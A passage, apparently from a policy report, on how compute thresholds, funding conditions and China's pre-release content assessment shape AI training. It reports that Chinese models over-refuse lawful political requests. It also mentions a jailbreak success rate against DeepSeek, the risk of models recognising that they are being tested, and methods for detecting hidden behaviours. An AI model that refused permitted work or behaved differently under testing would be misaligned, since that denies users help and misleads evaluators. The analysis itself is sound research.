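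The other problem is that estimates of training compute are imprecise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of three of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. All of these margins are wider than the range in which the test looks for bunching. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so even GPT-4 might have been below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

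Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores when a developer publishes almost nothing about a model. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. If a developer deliberately stopped training at 9.5 × 10^24, the model could easily be listed at 2 × 10^25, and anyone looking for models held just below the threshold would miss it.

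Which side of a threshold a model falls on sometimes depends on a judgment call. Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 10^25 FLOP instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier model that Inflection said had used about 10^25.

The claim that the EU threshold led at least one developer to train a smaller model is "possible". The AI Office is in a better position to test it, since developers have to give it their compute figures. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, advises developers to confirm which of their models the rules cover and to document the basis for that analysis. Those documents could show whether anyone discussed the threshold before the developer settled the size of a training run. If the AI Office found that declared figures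 clustered just below the threshold, it would still have to rule out that companies had adjusted what they reported, as in the French case.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, released only months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU duties took effect, so the timing could suggest that regulation influenced the change.

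Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, a cause unrelated to law. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed methods for training models to reason at length, which made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimates that a lab could use these methods to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

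OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. It could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more post-training data. The company was short of time because Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

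Other evidence supports this account. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company was using its chips for experiments and was neither short of them nor trying to use fewer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the same shift at other labs, and notes that Grok 4, despite its enormous pre-training run, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. xAI was subject to the same European rules as the other labs, yet it had scaled up pre-training.

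A smaller training run also would not have freed GPT-5 from the EU's safety duties. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models at release, so it met the Act's definition of systemic risk regardless of how much compute it took. OpenAI had signed the part of the EU code that applies only to models with systemic risk. The claim that the EU threshold led OpenAI to make GPT-5 smaller therefore gets the rating "no path".

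The claim that California's 10^26 threshold influenced OpenAI's training decisions is harder to dismiss completely, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 used. Epoch AI's table gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. But the governor signed SB 53 more than seven weeks after GPT-5's release, so OpenAI would have had to plan its flagship model around an unfinished bill with small fines. No document rules this out, but the evidence gives no reason to believe it.

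Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to do this kind of post-training at a larger scale. If OpenAI had been limiting compute to stay under a legal threshold, its later models should have stayed small too. A reliable compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra would help show which explanation is right.

### Limits on size and triggers for duties

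No threshold now in force prohibits large training runs, but some proposed treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and separates strict thresholds, above which training is banned, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals give figures, with strict thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

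A strict limit at 10^24 FLOP would immediately affect the size of every frontier run, and researchers could see the effect with little need for a bunching test. Existing rules let developers choose the size of their runs. They mainly determine who has safety and disclosure duties, and any influence on training comes through those duties. For example, if a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then delays it because of a test in its safety framework, it has changed a training decision without changing the amount of training compute, which is what the threshold is based on.

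The thresholds also leave out much of a lab's compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's weights, which would exclude most failed experiments.

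### Can developers avoid the thresholds?

Legal and technical analysts agree that a developer can get a strong model without a large training run. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe several ways to do this. Broadly, a developer can build on existing models, or have its model use more compute when answering questions instead of during training. Every regime that *Beyond Training* reviewed bases its duties on training compute, and none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after release.

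OpenAI's reasoning models use more compute per answer because it makes them better at mathematics and coding, and they would do so even without government compute thresholds. To show that a developer was avoiding a threshold, a researcher would need evidence that it chose a more expensive or less effective method because of how the law counts compute.

The EU has several defences against companies avoiding its compute threshold. The one-third rule covers heavy modification, the Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, and the Commission can designate a model on the basis of its capabilities. California has no equivalent power to designate a model below its threshold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

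### How many models will the thresholds cover?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 others that Epoch could not rule out. Two forecasts from spring 2025 indicate how fast the number might grow.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning: April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning: end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
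| Epoch AI: 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI: 2030 | – | More than 200 (about 60 to 530) |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the industry would have and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the likely size of the largest training run each year. Both count models worldwide, and the law will cover fewer. The AI Act, for instance, does not cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe.

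Epoch AI states that its forecast does not account for regulation reducing the number of models above a threshold. The forecast could therefore provide the bunching test's missing baseline of what would happen without the rule, but it is far too imprecise. If researchers counted 25 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 instead of 30, five developers might have held back because of SB 53, or investment might just have grown a little more slowly than expected.

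Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Developers would find it harder to aim just below this threshold, because when planning a run they could not know how large their rivals' models would be by the time it finished. For the same reason, they might not know which duties they were about to take on.

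### The case for thresholds as a first filter

The strongest criticism of compute thresholds is that governments care about what a model can do, and training compute has become a weaker indicator of that. Erben and colleagues attribute the weaker link to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and frequent updates that make it harder to tell one model from the next. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. When legislators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, only a handful of models had reached it.

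Erben and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine in other ways. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies. They recommend updating the threshold regularly. *Beyond Training* also accepts thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

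This is a good defence, and it implies that a threshold works best when it doesn't change the size of anyone's training run. A developer that trims its data by 2% to stay under the threshold doesn't make its model safer, and the regulator no longer hears about the model.

Companies near the threshold can also press their government to get it raised. Epoch AI estimates that the French developer Mistral trained its two largest models of 2024 with 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as the French and German position might suggest, the presumption would no longer cover models of that size, even if their training stayed the same.

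Raising the threshold would also give researchers a better test than any they have now of whether it causes models to cluster just under 10^25 FLOP. Developers would no longer have a reason to stay below that level, so any clustering the threshold had caused should disappear from later models, while clustering caused by the popularity of 70-billion-parameter models would remain.

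## Conditions attached to public money and computing power

Compute thresholds apply to developers who buy or rent their own chips. A government that supplies the chips or pays for them can set terms before training begins. It can specify the data, the languages the model must cover, the tests it must pass and whether the developer must publish the weights. Changes are easiest at this stage. For example, a developer can filter dosage tables out of the data without having to repeat a training run.

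The funder can also enforce its terms easily by withholding the chips. That would end the project for a university team with no other way to train a large model. A company that can buy its own chips would lose only the cost of replacing the grant.

### Apertus

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, on the centre's research computer, Alps. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages using up to 4,096 chips. By the usual formula, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

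Developers who respect a website's robots.txt file normally follow the version in force when the crawler visited. The Apertus team collected the January 2025 versions from up to two million of the largest domains and applied them to all its web data back to 2013. If a pharmacists' association first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its pages from 2015. Where the team couldn't retrieve a file, it kept the pages. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

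The team also changed the training objective to leave about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation that corrects the weights. This makes it harder for a model to memorise a passage word for word.

The data filter seems to have done little harm to performance. Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, ran experiments with small models. The model trained on filtered data averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge, compared with 42.5% for the one trained on unfiltered data. When they removed another 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

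The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, which are common on biomedical sites. A model trained this way might therefore be weaker on drug doses. But the filter missed a lot of text that other websites had republished. The share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* fell by only about a quarter.

It is less clear whether a funder required any of this. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the filter as their own design choice, meant to respect website owners' wishes and satisfy the data provisions of the EU AI Act "and similar regulations". Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to models that developers offer in the EU. The claim that the Act led the team to filter its data is "supported", while the claim that a funding condition did is only "possible".

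The team's public status probably influenced its work in less direct ways. The team had no product to protect, so it could publish its filtering code, data recipes and checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore check that the filter was part of the training pipeline. It also wrote training examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with too few speakers to interest most companies.

### South Korea's rule against borrowed weights

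South Korea launched a competition in June 2025 to build a national AI model, and the government supplies the teams with chips. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models. The government also required teams to train their own models instead of adapting someone else's, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology.

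Five teams entered the first evaluation, which ended on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. The science ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, although many had expected it to eliminate only one team. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud failed on "sovereignty" because of the weights in its encoder, a component that converts inputs such as images into a form the rest of the model can use. Digital Today reported that the deciding question was whether a team had built its model "from scratch".

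That phrase is hard to define because almost every developer uses published designs and public datasets, and an encoder may be a small part of the whole system. The argument for a strict rule is that borrowed weights carry the effects of data and training that the borrower can't inspect, but such a rule also makes a team use scarce chips to reproduce a component it could download free.

The ministry allowed ten days for objections and invited new applicants, including the teams it had just eliminated, to compete for an extra place (Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026)). Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not interested, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Their refusals suggest that a large company with its own chips could do without the place.

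The rule probably changed how some teams trained. Upstage had built an earlier model, SOLAR 10.7B, on weights from the French developer Mistral, and SK Telecom had built A.X 4.0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Both companies then entered the competition with models they presented as built from scratch. The claim that the rule led at least one team to train from scratch when it would otherwise have borrowed weights is "supported". Some doubt remains because Korean customers may also have wanted a home-grown model, and SK Telecom had trained some earlier models itself.

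The builders made other choices themselves, including the size of their models. SK Telecom's second entry had 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion. LG also made its model much larger. The co-head of its AI research called this a strategic choice it had to make to compete with frontier models (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). The 95% target also favoured larger models, so it is "possible" that the programme led the teams to train them.

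The scoring could also affect post-training. In the second evaluation, in August 2026, the ministry allocated 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts' judgments and 25 to users' ratings. It then eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined after the first round. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on an independent index of AI performance, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif asked the ministry for its detailed scores.

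The gap between the first and last teams was 4.0 points on the ministry's benchmarks, 2.4 points among experts and 5.0 points among users, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*. A team could therefore win on benchmarks and still finish last overall. The teams that advanced, who were promised more chips, had good reason to train their next models to please users.

That incentive depends on the final evaluation taking place. The ministry has been reviewing whether to hold it, though the science minister says the project will continue. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate programme for frontier AI in March.

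### Public budgets and private spending

The new Korean programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.2 billion at 1,450 won to the dollar. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, and at that rate the four companies would spend as much as the Korean programme's entire budget in less than two days.

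The comparison is rough because the companies' figures include buildings and equipment unrelated to training. But even if only a tenth of the money went to training, that would still be more than 20 times the Korean budget.

A small grant could still persuade a lab to accept a condition that costs it little. Suppose a government offered a frontier lab $100 million of computing time if it left dosage tables out of its next model's training data. If the filter cost $1 million and customers didn't mind, the lab would probably accept. If the government also required the lab to publish the model's weights, the lab might lose billions of dollars in sales, so it would refuse. This is one reason public programmes that require openness attract universities and start-ups more than the largest labs.

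### Land, power, permits and chips

The largest labs don't need public money, but they need sites for data centres and electricity to run them. In his last week in office, President Biden tried to attach conditions to both. His order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the defence and energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier data centres.

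The companies would have paid market value for the land and all the costs of building on it. The order directed the departments to include conditions in the leases where the law allowed and they judged it appropriate.

| Condition | What it could have affected |
|---|---|
| Submit a plan of the training work proposed for the site | What the government knew before a run began |
| Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Tests of any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site |
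| Take part in recurring national security assessments | Tests of models developed at the site |
| Meet security standards, including for model weights | Protection against theft |
| Obtain enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | The cost and timing of the data centre |
| Buy a share of advanced chips made in the US, or plan to qualify such chips for use | The choice of chip supplier |

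The evaluation agreement was the condition most relevant to training. It would have covered a model run at the site even if the lab had trained it elsewhere, so a lab could not have avoided it by moving the training run. But the order did not require a model to achieve any particular result, so a lab could have let the government test a model, received a worrying report and continued.

According to the legal reference site Counsel Stack, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, the same day he signed the order on "woke AI". The revocation ended the instruction to write evaluation agreements into leases. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), is meant to speed up permits. Biden's order had set a target of starting construction by January 2026, so no lab could have trained a model in a data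 centre built under its terms before Trump revoked it. The claim that those terms changed a frontier model is therefore rated "no path".

The government has since moved further from compulsory tests. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release but explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had proposed access 90 days before release.

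Conditions on the use of federal sites could strongly influence training decisions because delay is expensive. Suppose a data centre would earn a lab $5 million a day, and a federal site would be ready six months sooner than the best private one. That head start would be worth about $900 million, enough to justify repeating a $500 million pre-training run if the lease required it. A one-month head start would be worth about $150 million, which would pay for more post-training but not a new pre-training run.

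The lab's alternatives, such as building on private land or going abroad, therefore matter more than the size of its data centre. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was offering AI companies a haven free of regulation.

Labs and cloud companies need American export licences to ship advanced chips to some countries. A US rule of January 2025 would have given large cloud companies a general authorisation if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The rule's terms for cloud companies covered where the chips were and who could access them. A licence could go further and require tests of the models trained on those chips.

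### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Trump administration has also used funding conditions to try to weaken state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order of 11 December 2025, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". States with such laws would lose access to part of the estimated $21 billion left over from a federal broadband programme (NTIA, 2026). It also told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on states not enforcing these laws.

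This condition could affect a lab only if a state repealed its law or stopped enforcing it, and the lab then dropped a test or data practice it had kept because of that law. Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline for the list and still had not published it in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Lawfare argued that the broadband statute, which never mentions AI, does not clearly allow the condition. States kept passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. California's SB 53 remains in force, so the claim that the condition has loosened a lab's training by removing that law is rated "no path".

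The tactic could still work later. In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money despite warnings that the terms would effectively nullify its net neutrality law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The state disputes those terms and says it still wants to enforce the law. That law covers internet providers, but a legislature might face the same choice between federal money and an AI law.

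### What would make conditions matter at the frontier

A government would have to offer something a lab can't quickly get elsewhere, and a fast connection to the power grid is probably a better candidate than cash. It would also help if several governments agreed on similar terms, so that a lab couldn't escape them by choosing another country.

To affect training, the terms would have to specify a training decision. An agreement to "facilitate" evaluations leaves the lab free to ignore the results. A lease could require the lab to test a checkpoint halfway through a training run and stop the run if the model fails. The government would need staff who could judge the test, and the lab would need some protection against political misuse of the lease.

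The conditions would also have to last, because data centres take years to build. Biden's order was in force for just over six months, but a signed lease is harder to cancel than an order telling departments what to put in one. Publishing the lease would help researchers, because a dated condition on data or tests, signed before the training run began, would be far better evidence of why a company trained a model as it did than the company's later explanation.

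## China's content assessment before release

In China, a company has to pass a content assessment before it can offer the public a chatbot that might influence opinion. This requirement applies even to developers who don't want government chips or money, whom a funder's terms could not reach. The rules cover both training data and test results. They also address discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but a central purpose is censorship, to keep chatbots from saying things that the Communist Party does not want people to read.

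### From the 2023 measures to the 2025 standard

Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies must guard against discrimination when they select training data and optimise models. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content through screening and retraining.

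Before release, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025. Officials can require a company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, according to Mondaq's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Officials also visit companies. An employee in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that a special team "sat in our conference room to do the audit", as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

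*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (AGORA), a technical document from February 2024, sets out how companies should assess themselves and directs them to submit the report when they file. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The agency classes the standard as recommended, but the standard supports the compulsory filing, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble getting approval.

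The table gives the main pass marks, with results for an imaginary lab.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Imaginary lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | 6.2% on one web forum: must drop the forum |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% clean | 97.5%: pass |
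| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 98.6%: pass |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% clean | 934 clean (93.4%): pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%): pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%): fail |

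The lab fails because its model refused 18 questions it should have answered, and the limit was 15. One bad result is enough to fail the assessment of the model's output. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a filter that blocked every mention of politics would also fail.

A lab also needs some margin. If a model wrongly refuses 4% of such questions on average, there is still about a 15% chance that it will refuse more than 15 in a random sample of 300.

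Because more than 5% of the forum's posts were unacceptable, the data rule requires the lab to give up the whole source, including the 93.8% of posts that were acceptable.

The 90% test is the most useful for tracing policy into training decisions, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A lab therefore can't pass the test by adding an output filter. A system prompt might help because it acts before the model answers, but post-training is the more obvious way to comply. The standard is less explicit about whether a refusal has to come from the model itself, so a filter's refusals may still count.

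### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

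In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with one in Chinese cities.

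The models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. Similarly, Chinese social media censors have often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

American models showed a smaller gap of the same kind, refusing 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. Chinese law is unlikely to explain this, but American labs may worry about users who organise petitions in a country where this is dangerous. Liu and colleagues also compared how much more the Chinese and American models refused political requests than other harmful ones, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The comparison within each model is therefore better evidence than the comparison between countries.

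Neither study shows that training changed, because both sent most or all of their questions through companies' online interfaces, where a filter may sit between the model and the user. Liu and colleagues' refusal counts include blocks by a platform's content review, such as an error message from Alibaba's Qwen.

### Filters on the service and refusals in the weights

Chinese companies use filters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes real-time censorship on three hosted chatbots, tested from accounts set to New York. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that the services sometimes deleted whole conversations. Companies can censor chatbots in these ways without changing how they train their models.

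Downloadable weights provide a better test, because anyone can run them without the company's filters. If the model still avoids the subject, the behaviour must come from training. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the downloadable version of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, censored itself. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive questions about China, it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock answer in the government's phrasing or, less often, a refusal.

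Researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that other companies' models flagged as harmful. Because they included only censored prompts, the collection can't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. On 86 of those topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions.

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. Part of the difference from R1 arises because the prompts were ones R1 was known to censor. Six smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples from R1, censored fewer than 1%. Naseh and colleagues think those examples may have included a few censored answers. Training on R1's output evidently didn't transfer the censorship unless the examples contained it, which suggests that particular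 post-training data caused it.

The US government's testers at CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights themselves and asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI may be biased because it works for a government that competes with China, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the test.

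In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a public model to copy the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Prompts related to political censorship ranked far higher on this difference than chance would predict, which suggests that Qwen2.5 handles those subjects unusually. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it links to agreement with the Chinese government. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that other groups have since changed R1's political answers without retraining it from scratch.

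### Could Chinese text on the web explain it?

A model trained on Chinese text will absorb some official views without instruction from a regulator. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media in training data can influence models that the Chinese government doesn't regulate. For instance, *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Censors have also removed so much from the Chinese web that a model may know less about some events.

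Training on web text probably explains part of the slant, but it explains the refusals poorly. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin made much more difference than the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which shouldn't have happened if Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious. And training on web text wouldn't obviously make a reasoning model stop reasoning when someone mentions Taiwan.

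*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models sometimes decline to answer because they don't recognise the politician they are asked about, so not every refusal is censorship.

China's older censorship system could also explain the refusals, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Chinese internet companies had to remove political content long before 2023, and a company launching a chatbot would have expected trouble even without the new measures. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study based on a version from before the measures, refused least often. But it is a single model with academic origins, so it is weak evidence of what the measures added.

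The claim that Chinese content rules, old and new together, led at least one developer to train a model to avoid political subjects is graded "supported". The behaviour is in the weights, the avoided subjects match the content the rules prohibit, and customers outside China have no reason to want it. An internal record giving the rules as the reason for the training would raise the grade to "shown", but no such record from DeepSeek or Alibaba is public.

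The claim that the 2025 standard's specific pass marks changed a model is only "possible", because R1 came out before the final text, though a draft had been available since May 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, so parts of it may describe what they were already doing.

The best evidence about training data comes from the regulator. Its report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling. It also says that two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, blocked sensitive content more accurately, which sounds like better filters. The claim that enforcement changed BaiChuan's training data is "supported", although the regulator had an interest in reporting success.

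### Training for the exam

The regulator required companies to write between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions for the assessment, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, according to a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. About half of the questions to decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the party. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* reports that specialised agencies now help companies train their chatbots to pass.

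The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. A company that builds its own question bank can also train on very similar questions, though it can't be sure what officials will ask.

Such training can require few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. Qwen is a Chinese model, so it may have been easier to train to censor.

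If a company expects $200 million a year in sales from a Chinese chatbot and sees a 10% chance of losing a year's sales by failing the assessment, its expected loss is $20 million. Preparing a few thousand examples and fine-tuning a small model on them would cost far less. Retraining may well be the cheapest sufficient response here, because the test covers the model's raw output.

Training for a narrow test can still change behaviour outside it. In the Taiwan experiment, the model also began to censor other political topics. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that involved criticising a government but not organising people. Three of the four could reliably tell the two apart when asked to classify the requests, so they weren't refusing out of confusion. The standard penalises needless refusals only on its own list of questions, so companies have little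 reason to avoid them elsewhere.

Passing the assessment is also weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek had trained its models to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square much more reliably than to resist misuse.

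Censorship can also vary by language. NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That would fit a company preparing mainly for questions in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues got many refusals in English from a later Kimi model. The models they tested deflected more often in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, so counting only refusals would have missed some of the censorship.

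### What other governments could copy

China's rules have visible effects on models because a company can't launch without passing the assessment, the pass marks are numerical, and officials can inspect the data and question the model themselves. Outsiders can compare the resulting models with foreign ones and, when a company publishes its weights, check whether the behaviour persists without filters. American demands for politically neutral answers have no comparable public pass marks, and CAISI and its British counterpart can test models before release but can't block them.

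Another government could use the same method to enforce the imaginary ban on naming drug doses. It could write 500 questions that a model should refuse, such as how much of a medicine to take, and 500 that it should answer, such as what the medicine treats. It could then test the raw model and withhold approval until the results were good enough. A lab would probably respond by post-training the model, and outsiders could measure the change.

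The method would work less well for dangers that don't appear in a single answer. A tester can see at once whether a chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square, but needs much longer to find out whether a model would help a skilled chemist over several weeks. Passing would also be less informative if the model could recognise that it was being tested.

China's regulator can also fine or shut down companies, and it enforces vague bans on political speech. A democracy should not want to copy these powers. In the United States, a law that made a chatbot's release depend on its political answers would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Precise pass marks and access to raw models don't require censorship, but a government that adopted them would still have to decide which answers were wrong, and later governments could use the same system.
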